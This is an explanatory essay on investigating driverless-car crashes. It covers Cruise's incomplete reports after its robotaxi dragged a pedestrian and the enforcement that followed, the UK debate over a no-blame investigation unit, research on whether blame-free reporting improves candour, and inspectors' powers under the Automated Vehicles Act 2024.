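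Cruise also had to describe the crash in writing under NHTSA's standing order, including what happened afterwards. A paralegal drafted the first report, and a deputy general counsel was among those responsible for approving it. Neither that report nor the next, a week later, mentioned the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million over the two reports (Hawkins, *Cruise hit with $1.5 million fine for failing to report robotaxi crash*). NHTSA had received the full video on the afternoon after the crash, which is the best evidence that Cruise was not trying to hide the dragging from the agency altogether.

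Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, while the lawyers were judging Cruise's conduct as a whole, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. Still, readers should be cautious about a law firm's finding on the intentions of a company that is paying it.

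### What the authorities did

San Francisco police found the Nissan's driver most at fault and cited the pedestrian as well. The regulators and prosecutors concentrated on Cruise.

| Authority | What it did | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, because of how the car behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging | An immediate end to driverless service in California. To get its permits back, Cruise had to provide a root cause analysis and explain its omissions. |
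| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | Requested data on 5 October and, on 1 December, ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalised for incomplete and misleading statements | The full video on 19 October. In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 and fuller reporting of collisions. |
| NHTSA | Opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 October, covering this crash and three other incidents with pedestrians | A recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023, with software that would have kept the car still after this collision, and later the $1.5 million penalty |
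| Federal prosecutors | Charged Cruise in November 2024 over the false report | A $500,000 fine, a safety compliance programme and annual progress reports. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. |

The utilities commission also helped to make the lawyers' findings public. A judge at the commission ordered Cruise to attach a copy of the report to its settlement papers. Twelve days later, Cruise told regulators that its board had chosen to release the report "in full transparency". Prosecutors later counted the publication in Cruise's favour when they agreed to defer prosecution.

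NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2025. According to Reuters, the agency cited the recall and GM's decision to shut the business down, and noted that none of the cars were still on public roads. Those were sensible reasons for a defect regulator to stop, but the inquiry ended without settling how much caution driverless cars across the industry should show around pedestrians.

### Koopman's reconstruction

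Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to draw more general lessons. He had already tried in *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023), a blog post from the month of the crash, but the crash reports he used omitted the dragging, so Cruise had misinformed outside engineers as well as regulators.

After the two firms' reports came out, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their separate timelines into one. The combined timeline showed several things that the firms had played down in their conclusions. The robotaxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman thought this might have broken a California rule that requires drivers to take care, and slow down or act as necessary, when approaching someone in a crosswalk. The prediction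 was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond to what happened next.

His timeline also shows that remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. One later recalled that they could "see and hear the bumps". If the car had waited for them, they could have told it to stay where it was. Cruise's crisis team took more than six hours to discover what some of these workers had apparently witnessed. A bystander called the emergency services, and the two firms' reports contain no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

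Koopman criticised Exponent for changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treated the car as a highly capable machine when justifying its acceleration towards a pedestrian, but like a human driver with ordinary reactions when explaining why the car could not stop. It then made allowances for immature software when describing how the car lost track of someone a few feet away.

His advice to other developers included the following:

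- Treat a crash in the next lane as a danger, because nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up.
- After a collision, keep the car still until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who may be underneath, and give remote staff a moment to look.
- Have remote staff call the emergency services as soon as they suspect an injury, and script how they pass bad news to the company's crisis team.
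- Preserve the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs, as well as its driving data.
- Pause the fleet after a major event, and correct any misunderstanding among regulators immediately.

He also argued that Cruise had taken safety drivers out of its cars too early, because a person in the driver's seat could have prevented the dragging. In a follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he repeated the advice about waiting for remote confirmation.

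These are useful lessons, but Koopman had no access to the logs or the staff. He had to assume that the missing passages did not contradict the rest, and he warned readers to expect both reports to show Cruise in the best possible light. His paper had no outside funding, and no company or regulator was required to respond to it.

The response to at least one later crash matched his recommendation. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo may already have worked this way before the Cruise crash, so this is not evidence that it learned from Cruise.

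### What enforcement achieved and what it missed

Enforcement was fast. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads 22 days after the crash, and Cruise suspended driverless service everywhere within days. The recall came a month after the crash. By comparison, the NTSB took about two years to report its findings on two fatal Ford crashes from early 2024. At that pace, a final report on the Cruise crash would have come out in 2025, and it would have offered little protection if cars with the fault had still been carrying passengers.

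Enforcement also exposed how Cruise had dealt with officials. An NTSB investigation would certainly have found the dragging, since the car recorded it, and the NTSB's party rules would have barred Cruise from giving reporters its own version of events. But the NTSB would have had less reason to establish who at Cruise knew what at 6 a.m., because what they knew did not contribute to the woman's injuries. The public learned this because Cruise's honesty was the issue and its permits were at stake. As Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel could also read messages to and from the company's lawyers, which an outside investigator would not normally see.

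The same pressure made it harder to learn from the people involved. Cruise had already laid off 24% of its workforce in December when Quinn Emanuel found out that two remote assistance workers had witnessed the crash. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The lawyers also failed to interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused to talk after losing their jobs. A safety investigator might have reached these witnesses in the first week, and could have offered them some assurance that the purpose was not to blame them.

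The clearest weakness of the official proceedings is that they led to so few demands on anyone but Cruise. Quinn Emanuel addressed its recommendations to Cruise, and most concerned dealing with regulators: a small crisis team, better training, and a senior engineer and a lawyer to approve crash reports. Exponent identified causes but made no recommendations. The recall changed Cruise's software, and the agreement with prosecutors bound only Cruise. A year after the crash, GM closed the robotaxi business these measures were meant to improve.

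Other developers could read the recall notice and the unredacted parts of Exponent's report, and a competent safety team would have checked its own cars for the same weakness. But no authority asked developers to do this or published their answers. The NTSB could have sent each of them a recommendation and recorded whether they replied, although Tesla's failure to reply after 2017 shows how little that can achieve.

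An independent investigator could also have examined the regulators' role. Koopman suggested that Cruise may have programmed its cars to clear the road quickly because it had been criticised when stranded robotaxis blocked traffic. California required driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe stop after something goes wrong, and the Cruise car was moving to reach that condition when it dragged the woman. It is reasonable to ask whether the state's rules and the city's complaints had encouraged a car to move when it should have stayed still, but the DMV and the utilities commission were poorly placed to investigate this because the answer might have implicated them.

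## The British debate over a specialist investigation unit

Britain has branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents, but in 2018 it had none for roads. That year the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, to review the rules for self-driving vehicles. By January 2022 the commissions had published three consultation papers and a final report. Their proposals included a specialist unit to investigate crashes involving automated vehicles without assigning blame.

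Most of the organisations that replied supported the unit, though they disagreed about which events it should investigate and how it should work with the police. The university research project Driverless Futures? raised the most serious objection, arguing that a no-blame approach suits mature, tightly regulated industries and that self-driving was not yet one of them.

### How the proposal developed

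In their first paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether Britain should have a specialist branch to investigate high-profile automated vehicle crashes, or whether police forces should get specialist help instead. They noted that 1,720 people had died on Britain's roads in the year to September 2017, while no large passenger aircraft had had a fatal accident in the UK since 1999 and no passenger had died in a train collision since 2007. Of the three forms of transport, only road lacked a specialist investigator. Successive governments had refused to create one, arguing that police and coroners already had the experience and that a new body could not cope with so many crashes over such a wide area.

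In the replies, many safety groups wanted a branch, while others worried about its cost and duplicating police work. One respondent, Heather Bradshaw-Martin, argued that automation would make road crashes more like air and marine accidents, which often result from mistakes in how people and a complex control system interact. She thought police investigation suited crashes that had more to do with human intentions.

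In December 2020 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their third paper, which proposed a unit with three tasks:

- to analyse data on collisions involving automated vehicles
- to investigate the most serious, complex or high-profile collisions
- to recommend safety improvements without allocating blame.

The unit could keep a central database and fully investigate only a few crashes, much as the NTSB does. The commissions expected it to examine matters outside the usual scope of a road crash inquiry, such as a company's safety management. They cited a study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, that used the Tempe crash to show how many separate factors can contribute to one collision. They also hoped that data from many incidents would show whether automated vehicles were meeting the government's safety standard.

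Of the 82 respondents who answered the question about the unit, 67 agreed (82%), four disagreed and 11 gave some other answer. These figures are a poor guide to general opinion. Manufacturers, developers and operators made up 20% of all respondents to the third paper, and the police and emergency services 2%, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's interim summary, *Automated Vehicles* (2021). The question also combined all three tasks, so those who agreed may have wanted different kinds of unit.

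The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission nevertheless gave "the high level of support" as their reason for recommending the unit in January 2022. Their final recommendation was narrower than the proposal: the unit would investigate only "serious, complex and high-profile collisions", while the in-use regulator would measure how safely automated vehicles drove. The "and" is probably a drafting slip, since the report uses "or" just before, so a crash would probably not need to meet all three descriptions. The recommendation does not mention blame, though the report describes a body like the existing accident investigation branches.

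The commissions left open whether the unit should stand alone. The Department for Transport had begun consulting in October 2021 on a branch to investigate all road collisions, and the commissions thought this branch, if created, should also cover automated vehicles. In August 2022 the UK government reprinted the recommendation in its plans for self-driving vehicles. The explanatory notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which created statutory inspectors, list those plans and the three consultation papers as background (*Related documents*, 2024).

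### What supporters expected from the unit

The fullest record of the debate is the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). In it, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) argues that automated cars will probably malfunction in ways "unfamiliar to coroners or police officers". RoSPA took this almost word for word from the commissions' first paper, so it shows agreement but is not separate evidence. The point is still sound, because marks on the road at Tempe could not have shown police that Uber's software erased Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

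Highways England, which ran the main roads, thought police forces would have "little to no knowledge" of how to analyse data from automated vehicles. A team at Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, expected the police to remain good at establishing what had happened in a crash, perhaps with less effort because the vehicle would have recorded so much. But it thought that explaining why the crash had happened would require people who understood robotics and could find errors in complex software.

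Other supporters wanted to concentrate this expertise in one place. The consultancy KPMG expected the same problems to recur across the country, so it suggested that local police could collect the data and a central team could analyse it. Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, gave the example of an odd road layout that several companies' vehicles handle badly. Each company might see one strange incident and blame its own software, but a unit with all the cases could see that they happened at the same kind of junction.

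The insurer AXA UK preferred a new unit to extra training for traffic police. It thought a unit would have more scope to develop expertise and promote a "no-blame collaborative culture of safety", and that treating roads like aviation and rail had symbolic value. The law firm Pinsent Masons predicted that manufacturers and developers "may be more inclined to provide data" if the unit did not allocate blame. The commissions had similarly warned in their third paper that developers who felt blamed for everything might become defensive and share little.

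But some supporters wanted to use the unit's work in ways that would give companies a reason to withhold evidence. AXA asked for the unit to share its incident reports with insurers. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted its findings to go to "select parties", because insurers already carry out many collision investigations and the work might overlap. Under a 2018 law, an insurer that compensates the victim of an automated vehicle crash can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so it could use the unit's findings against the company that had supplied the evidence. The Metropolitan Police had earlier suggested that police investigations could rely on the unit's reports, which means the findings could also be used against a company in a criminal case.

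The unit could publish its conclusions and still protect what witnesses told it, as the air accident investigators do. That would help an engineer who gave an interview more than it would help her employer, whose opponents would learn from the report which documents to ask for.

### Whether the police could do the job

Sceptics of a specialist unit included people close to police work or road engineering. Andrew Cox, of Lincolnshire Constabulary and the National Collision Investigation board, said forces already had dedicated teams for fatal, serious, complex and high-profile crashes. These teams reach the scene quickly, capture evidence, look after families and manage road closures. He thought a separate team for automated vehicles would add an unnecessary tier. Dean Hatton of the National Police Chiefs' Council could imagine a body that offered specialist advice, but he feared a hierarchy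 of investigations and expected the police to keep any case that might involve a crime or an inquest.

The Institute of Highway Engineers accepted that the police would need far more resources, perhaps in a central team serving several forces, but wanted chief constables to stay in control. It argued that a separate unit could not succeed without the power to take witness statements, under caution if necessary, and that this power would make it "in effect" a police force.

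Cox's argument is strong for the first few hours after a crash. A national unit with a small staff could not reach most crashes before the road reopened, and the commissions did not suggest that it should. The institute's argument is weaker. British police caution a suspect so that a court can later use the answers. A unit that prosecutes nobody doesn't need to caution anyone, and the existing branches already interview pilots, ships' officers and train drivers without being police forces. In some ways they are better placed than the police to ask questions, because a suspect under caution has good reason to say nothing.

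Many people who supported the unit also wanted the police to stay involved. Sally Kyd, a law professor at the University of Leicester, said the unit should add to police work, not replace it. Transport for London wanted the local police to keep leading collision investigations, with national help when the automated driving system (ADS) might be the cause. But investigators may not know whether the ADS was the cause until they have read its data, and by then the police may have been holding the car for weeks as evidence in a possible prosecution. The commissions acknowledged questions about who would secure the scene and how later inquiries would fit together, but their final recommendation did not settle them.

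### Which events to investigate

The RAC Foundation wanted the unit to investigate near misses as well as collisions. It cited the NTSB as a model, although the NTSB had done little investigation of near misses on the roads by then. Cycling UK went furthest, asking for an investigation of every collision and near miss. It wanted the unit to start as soon as possible, before the number of incidents grew "to unmanageable levels", so that the unit could remove flaws early. Richard Morris of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, wanted the unit to cover every automated vehicle collision, because a minor collision might expose a problem that would later cause a severe one. He also asked who would decide what counted as serious, complex or high-profile.

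HORIBA MIRA, an engineering and vehicle testing company, proposed selecting cases by "the overall risk to the public", considering both the likelihood and severity of an event. For example, one fault might have killed somebody, but only in a combination of fog and roadworks that occurs once in several years. Another might make cars brake slightly late at thousands of pedestrian crossings a day, but have caused only a few bruises so far. A unit that ranked crashes by injury would investigate the first fault and might never look at the second, which could easily kill more people.

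The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), which represents the motor industry, supported the unit only if it was limited to the most serious, complex or high-profile collisions. The police could then continue to handle everyday incidents, and the regulator could continue to monitor how vehicles performed. The SMMT also asked whether the unit could advise the regulator to raise or lower a penalty. The question deserved a clear answer, because a company would not believe that an investigation was free of blame if the investigators could recommend a bigger fine.

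Others thought it odd to create a unit for a handful of automated vehicles when human drivers were involved in nearly all road deaths. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, and Transport for West Midlands wanted the unit to cover any serious crash that offered lessons. Far more lives were at stake in ordinary crashes, but even the RAC Foundation, which had campaigned for more investigation of them, had called investigating every injury crash "probably impractical". It preferred to look for patterns in the data and study a sample in depth. The government gave it £480,000 in 2018 to try this with selected police forces.

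HORIBA MIRA's test is the most convincing of these proposals, but it requires good data on minor events before anyone chooses a case. The commissions' original unit would have analysed collision data itself, but under the final recommendation it would depend on the regulator or the companies to report patterns of minor injuries such as bruises. Cycling UK's approach could work for a year or two while fleets were small, and would help investigators learn which minor events were worth investigating later.

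### "Organised irresponsibility"

Driverless Futures? was led by Jack Stilgoe, the University College London researcher who had criticised Tesla's control over the lessons of its crashes. Its response, one of the 11 "other" answers, was not hostile to crash investigation. It praised the NTSB's motto, "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", but said an investigator would be only one part of the legal system. Other parts "should be asking where responsibility lies", instead of helping irresponsible people and companies escape blame.

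The project argued that people hurt in a collision may need redress, and that a system that seems to avoid blame will lose public trust. It also cautioned against assuming that self-driving vehicles will make existing liability rules unnecessary. Protection for consumers, and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, might matter more than before.

The project's central argument was that no-blame cultures belong in highly regulated industries with established technology, where the aim is to eliminate the remaining mistakes. The rules for self-driving vehicles were sparse, so a no-blame approach "could be seen as an endorsement of recklessness" and, if companies were testing prototypes in public, could become "organised irresponsibility". The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had used that phrase for societies in which many institutions help create a danger and none has to answer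 for it.

Regulation settles many questions before an accident happens. When an airliner crashes, a regulator has already certified the design, licensed the pilots and approved the maintenance programme. The investigator can leave blame aside because someone else has decided what is acceptable and can punish those who ignore it. With a prototype, the most important thing to judge may be the decision to put it on the road at all. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second employee from the car, and Arizona had no rule against either. An investigator who lists such decisions as contributing factors, alongside a pedestrian's choice of where to cross, may leave readers thinking they were the same kind of mistake.

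Aviation history gives the argument some support. ICAO did not write the no-blame purpose into Annex 13 until December 1975, when airlines had been flying jets for more than 20 years. Investigators may have avoided assigning blame long before then, so the date is only weak evidence. But no-blame investigation also developed alongside strict licensing, and Britain's record of no fatal airliner accidents since 1999 cannot show how much either contributed.

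There are also good arguments for creating the unit. A new technology fails in unfamiliar ways, so investigators can learn the most from its early crashes. If Britain waited until the industry was mature, it would have no investigator for those crashes. A no-blame inquiry can also reveal more about a powerful company than a search for someone to punish. After the Tempe crash, anyone who wanted to hold Uber responsible would have found more useful material in the NTSB's report than in the criminal case.

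The Cruise crash suggests the opposite, because pressure from regulators and prosecutors revealed what the company had told officials. Together, the two cases suggest that the real danger is a no-blame investigator working alone, as *Driverless Futures?* had warned.

### Who would still have to answer for a crash

The reply to the project is that others could still assign blame even if the unit did not. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their final report, sets out a wider scheme in which several other bodies would decide who was responsible. The table applies this scheme to the robotaxi that turned left after dark and broke a cyclist's leg.

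| Question | Who would deal with it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist? | The vehicle's insurer | Compensation without proof of fault. The insurer could then claim against the manufacturer. |
| Did the car break a traffic rule? | The in-use regulator | A warning, a civil penalty, an order to fix the problem or suspension of the vehicle's authorisation |
| Did the company mislead the regulator about safety? | The criminal courts | Prosecution of the company and responsible managers, with higher penalties if the deception was linked to a death or serious injury |
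| Did another road user commit an offence? | The police and criminal courts | Prosecution under existing law |
| Why did it happen, and how could others prevent it? | The investigation unit | Published recommendations and no penalty |

The regulator could also seek a search warrant if a company refused to hand over information or seemed likely to destroy it. Two thirds of respondents on that subject supported the new offences for withholding or misrepresenting safety information, though some in the industry wanted to require prosecutors to prove knowledge or intent. Corporate manslaughter law would still apply if a gross management failure caused a death.

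In principle this answers much of the objection, but the commissions wanted the regulator, too, to be slow to punish. A company would not automatically get the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction. The regulator would first discuss how the mistake had happened, with an emphasis on learning from it. Anyone in the driving seat would be immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drove itself. There were sensible reasons for each of these choices, but together they would mean that, after many crashes, nobody would try very hard to establish fault unless an insurer thought it could recover its money.

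The commissions also wanted to let the regulator recommend a "restorative conference", where senior managers would meet an injured person or a bereaved family to explain what had gone wrong. Most respondents liked the idea. One objected that the public would not like to see managers who had cut corners to save money escape criminal liability and merely discuss improvements with the dead person's relatives. The phrase "organised irresponsibility" expresses the same worry.

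The reply is weakest for prototypes, which Driverless Futures? was most concerned about. The regulator's sanctions applied to vehicles the government had authorised as self-driving, and a prototype on trial has no such authorisation to lose. In a British vehicle trial, the safety driver remains legally responsible for how the car drives. After a crash like the one at Tempe, someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position would therefore have faced prosecution, while the company would have been subject only to general criminal law and health and safety law.

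The final report's passage on the unit does not mention the objection. It reports the number of supporters, quotes two of them and makes the recommendation. The commissions could have pointed to the penalties elsewhere in the same report. They could also have said that the unit should not begin work until the regulator could use those penalties.

### Does protection from blame make people more candid?

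The commissions had little evidence for their claim about openness. They relied on what people in the industry had told them and on what the chief inspector of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch had told a committee of MPs in 2015. He said people had learned that his branch handled reports in "a very much no-blame environment". He knew the subject well, but he was describing his own organisation's success.

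Research on reporting systems offers a better test. The United States has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which issues pilots' licences and can suspend them, had tried collecting the reports itself in 1975. It then handed the task to NASA to reassure pilots that it would not learn their names. NASA removes identifying details, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Many people clearly trust the system, which has received well over a million reports, but that total does not show how many they would have submitted without the protections.

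In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes in confidence and without punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) reports that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, the fairest comparison, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled so suddenly, so controllers were almost certainly reporting events they would once have kept quiet about. But Denmark also made it an offence not to report, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the promise of protection and how much to the threat of punishment.

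Studies in health care suggest that fear of blame is only part of the reason staff don't report incidents. Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Both groups cited lack of feedback more often than any other barrier (58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses). Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report. If the same is true of remote assistance staff, showing them what changed after their last report might encourage reporting as much as promising not to punish them.

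Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* and found that the two groups gave similar answers. Patients sue less often in Canada, so Canadian doctors should have been noticeably more willing to admit mistakes if lawsuits were the main deterrent. Gallagher and colleagues suggested that the culture of medicine might be a bigger obstacle than the law. But the questions were about telling patients, which is harder in some ways than talking to an investigator, and people do not always behave as they say they would.

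These studies are about individuals, whereas Pinsent Masons' prediction was about companies. The closest evidence on an organisation comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which in the early 2000s began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The programme may not account for the whole fall, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. The study was also not fully independent, since one of the researchers ran the programme.

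The Michigan hospitals became more open while admitting fault and paying compensation, and they did not wait for a law to protect them. This weakens the claim that an organisation will be candid only if nobody blames it. But a hospital that insures itself and handles thousands of small claims can save money by settling early, whereas a robotaxi company that admits one serious fault may lose its investors and all its permits.

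The American crashes also show that a no-blame rule does not guarantee openness, though two companies are too few to prove much more. Uber and Tesla both dealt with the NTSB under the same rule, but Tesla still published its own account of the Mountain View crash and lost its place in the inquiry.

The commissions recommended that companies be required to co-operate with the investigation unit, and to disclose the data that regulators asked for, as a condition of having their vehicles authorised. Under such a duty, investigators could get a vehicle's logs without promising the company anything, but they would still need people to explain what the logs meant and why managers had ignored a warning. An employer could dismiss an engineer for talking even if investigators had promised not to assign blame. The aviation studies suggest that protection would help here, as long as it covered the person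 and not only the company.

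## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: what the inspectors may do

The law commissions did not settle how their proposed investigation unit would fit in with police inquiries. Parliament settled some of this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May that year. The Act requires the transport secretary to appoint one or more civil servants as inspectors. They will be able to demand a company's data, search its offices and, in principle, interview a witness before the police do.

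None of these powers is in force yet. The government plans to implement the Act in the second half of 2027. It first has to make regulations on matters that could affect how freely people talk to the inspectors, such as whether a court can use what they say.

Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on British roads. Authorised vehicles are those the government has accepted as able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. Establishing blame or liability for an incident is "no part of that purpose". Inspectors must use all their powers with their main purpose in view, so an inspector who searched an office to help a prosecutor build a case would be misusing the power.

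### Which incidents inspectors may investigate

Under section 62, an inspector may investigate an incident on a road if it arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and causes, or has the potential to cause, damage to a person or property. The NTSB's rules on road events refer to accidents and collisions, which left some doubt about whether they covered the school bus passings in Austin. The British wording leaves very little doubt, because it includes incidents that could have caused damage but did not, such as a driverless car passing children at a crossing without touching them.

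Inspectors may investigate an incident even if the automated vehicle was not at fault and did not hit anything. For example, they could investigate if a motorist overtook a stationary driverless taxi and struck an oncoming cyclist, because the incident would arise from the taxi's presence. They may also investigate some events away from the road, such as a collision in a private depot. They could investigate if depot technicians found that an update had disabled a taxi's side cameras, because that could have led to an incident on the road. Their powers also cover vehicles that have lost their authorisation, so a company cannot end an inquiry by giving the authorisation up.

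The Department for Transport's call for evidence of December 2025 gave examples of incidents that could qualify, including collisions with people, vehicles, bridges or walls, a sensor misreading, a vehicle fire, and whiplash in a passenger when nothing has hit the car. It also listed a near miss, or several near misses "on a system wide scale". The last example would cover the kind of fault HORIBA MIRA had in mind, in which many cars brake slightly late and few people are hurt. The department said inspectors might search data for such patterns.

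The Act lets inspectors investigate only incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. They could not have investigated the Uber crash at Tempe, because the car was a prototype, or the Tesla crashes, because those cars had only driver assistance. They could investigate crashes involving British equivalents of the Cruise and Waymo cars once the government had authorised those vehicles.

Regulations can narrow the scope further. In *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024), policy notes written while Parliament was considering the legislation, the previous government suggested excluding terrorism and suicide but keeping a cyber-attack in which someone took control of a vehicle to cause a motorway pile-up. It also suggested making some investigations compulsory, for example when more than two people had died or two automated vehicles were involved. Otherwise, the Act lets inspectors choose which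 cases to investigate.

### Demanding data and searching premises

Section 63 allows an inspector to require anyone to provide information or objects that she considers necessary for an investigation. She can also order people not to access, disturb, move or alter anything she specifies. Such an order could be especially useful for software, which a company might otherwise update before she can examine it. But barring updates to faulty software across a whole fleet would leave other people in danger, so it would usually be better for the inspector to secure a copy and let the company fix the other vehicles.

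An inspector normally needs a warrant to search premises without consent. A justice of the peace, or a sheriff in Scotland, can grant one after hearing evidence on oath that the search is necessary. The warrant lasts a month and usually covers a single visit at a reasonable hour. Once inside, the inspector may examine documents and equipment, operate computers and require people there to explain what she finds. She may take something away only if recording it would not be enough, so she would probably copy a server's data but seize a damaged sensor.

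An inspector may enter without consent or a warrant if she considers the search urgent and thinks waiting would undermine the investigation. Section 64 leaves that judgement to her, but the transport secretary must arrange regular publication of information on how inspectors use their search powers. If the only worry is that a company will delete a log, an order to preserve it would often be enough. An inspector may use reasonable force only with a constable present, and never to make somebody answer a question.

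Although the inspectors do not assign blame for a crash, section 66 makes it a crime to intentionally obstruct them, to refuse their demands without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly or recklessly give them a materially false or misleading answer. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described a collision but left out that the car had then dragged the victim. A manager who gave an inspector a similar account might face prosecution.

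The Department for Transport expects inspectors to use these powers as a last resort, when cooperation fails. It gives the example of someone who refuses to hand over critical evidence halfway through an investigation. Another example is an incident that neither the police nor the regulator has looked into, so nobody has collected evidence.

Inspectors will still depend on companies for expertise. Regulations under section 69 can allow inspectors to appoint outsiders and delegate some of their powers to them. *Automated Vehicles Bill* acknowledged that a manufacturer might be the only organisation with the tools to read a car's storage drive. It also suggested barring anyone with a commercial conflict of interest. A manufacturer always has such a conflict when its car has crashed, so a strict rule could exclude the only people able to retrieve the data. The regulations could instead limit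 what the company's engineers may do, as the NTSB's party system does.

### When the logs are abroad

Many developers are foreign companies, and their cars in Britain may send data to servers abroad. The Department for Transport said that inspectors might need compulsory powers to get evidence such as vehicle data held by a manufacturer outside the UK. But it also asked how to ensure that inspectors could get evidence held overseas, which suggests it doubted those powers would be enough.

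The Act only partly covers data stored abroad. During a search, an inspector may record information that is "accessible by means of" equipment on the premises. If staff in a company's Leeds office can open logs stored in California, the inspector can probably copy what they can see. This power will not help if the British office has no access to the logs, or if there is no British office. The Act also does not specify what happens if a foreign law forbids the company to release the data.

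A more reliable method would be to make access a condition of authorisation. Under section 14 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can require a company to collect certain information and share it with public authorities to keep its vehicles authorised. A company that broke this condition could lose its authorisation wherever it kept its servers. But the transport secretary would impose that sanction as part of the regulatory scheme, so the no-blame inspectors would be relying on someone else's threat of enforcement.

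### One near miss and three investigators

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a zebra crossing in Leeds on a wet November evening in 2028. A woman with a pushchair has already stepped out. The taxi brakes late and stops on the crossing, a metre from her, as she jumps back. A van behind the taxi swerves round it, mounts the pavement and drives away. Nobody is hurt, and the woman calls the police.

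The police want the taxi's logs because its cameras may have recorded the van's number plate. The in-use regulator wants the logs to find out whether the taxi broke the law by failing to give way. An inspector wants to know why the taxi braked late, and whether the company's other 399 taxis would do the same.

The inspector first has to hear about the incident. Section 71 allows regulations requiring chief police officers to report incidents. *Automated Vehicles Bill* expected the first rule to cover every incident involving an automated vehicle, even if no one was injured, and gave five working days as a possible deadline. If the taxi's onboard storage overwrote itself after a day, that would be too slow, and the inspectors would also need a quick telephone call. If the woman had gone home, the police would have had nothing to report, and the inspectors would have had to rely on the company's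 data.

Once she knows, the inspector orders the company to preserve the logs and demands a copy. She also asks for the recording of a remote assistance session, because the taxi had sent a query about the wet road a minute before the crash. By then the police have seized the taxi because they think it may still be dangerous. Under section 67, the inspector can require the police to let her examine the taxi and to share any data they have downloaded.

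Under the same section, an inspector can require a constable to let her interview a witness before anyone else does, even if that person is a suspect. The remote worker could therefore tell her about a confusing screen before any police interview. When officers trace the van driver the next morning, the inspector could ask to see him first as well. He might tell her that the taxi's brake lights came on too late for him to stop. The police might fear that this first interview would give him a chance to rehearse his story.

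Regulations could remove the priority that the Act gives inspectors. Ministers can specify when inspectors may not use their powers on the police and when a constable may refuse a request. In *Automated Vehicles Bill*, the previous government wrote that a parallel criminal investigation would have "first claim to evidence". It suggested that a constable might refuse a request that he judged would adversely affect his investigation. Under such a rule, the police could turn down most requests for a first interview with a suspect. A better rule would require a senior officer to give reasons for refusing and would distinguish requests that take the police little effort, such as copying a log, from those that could damage a prosecution.

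The regulator can get the logs without the inspector's help. Section 16 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out the purposes for which the transport secretary, on whose behalf the regulator will act, may demand information from a company. One is to investigate "whether, how or why" an authorised vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, and another is to check whether the vehicle still meets the test for authorisation. Both would apply in Leeds. The regulator could ask much the same questions about the late braking as the inspector, but it could respond to the answers with a fine or a suspension.

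### What the firewall would protect

The planned data firewall would protect evidence that only the inspector had, such as her interview with the remote worker or an engineer's account of why the software was slow to react. It would not keep the logs secret from the regulator, which can get them from the company.

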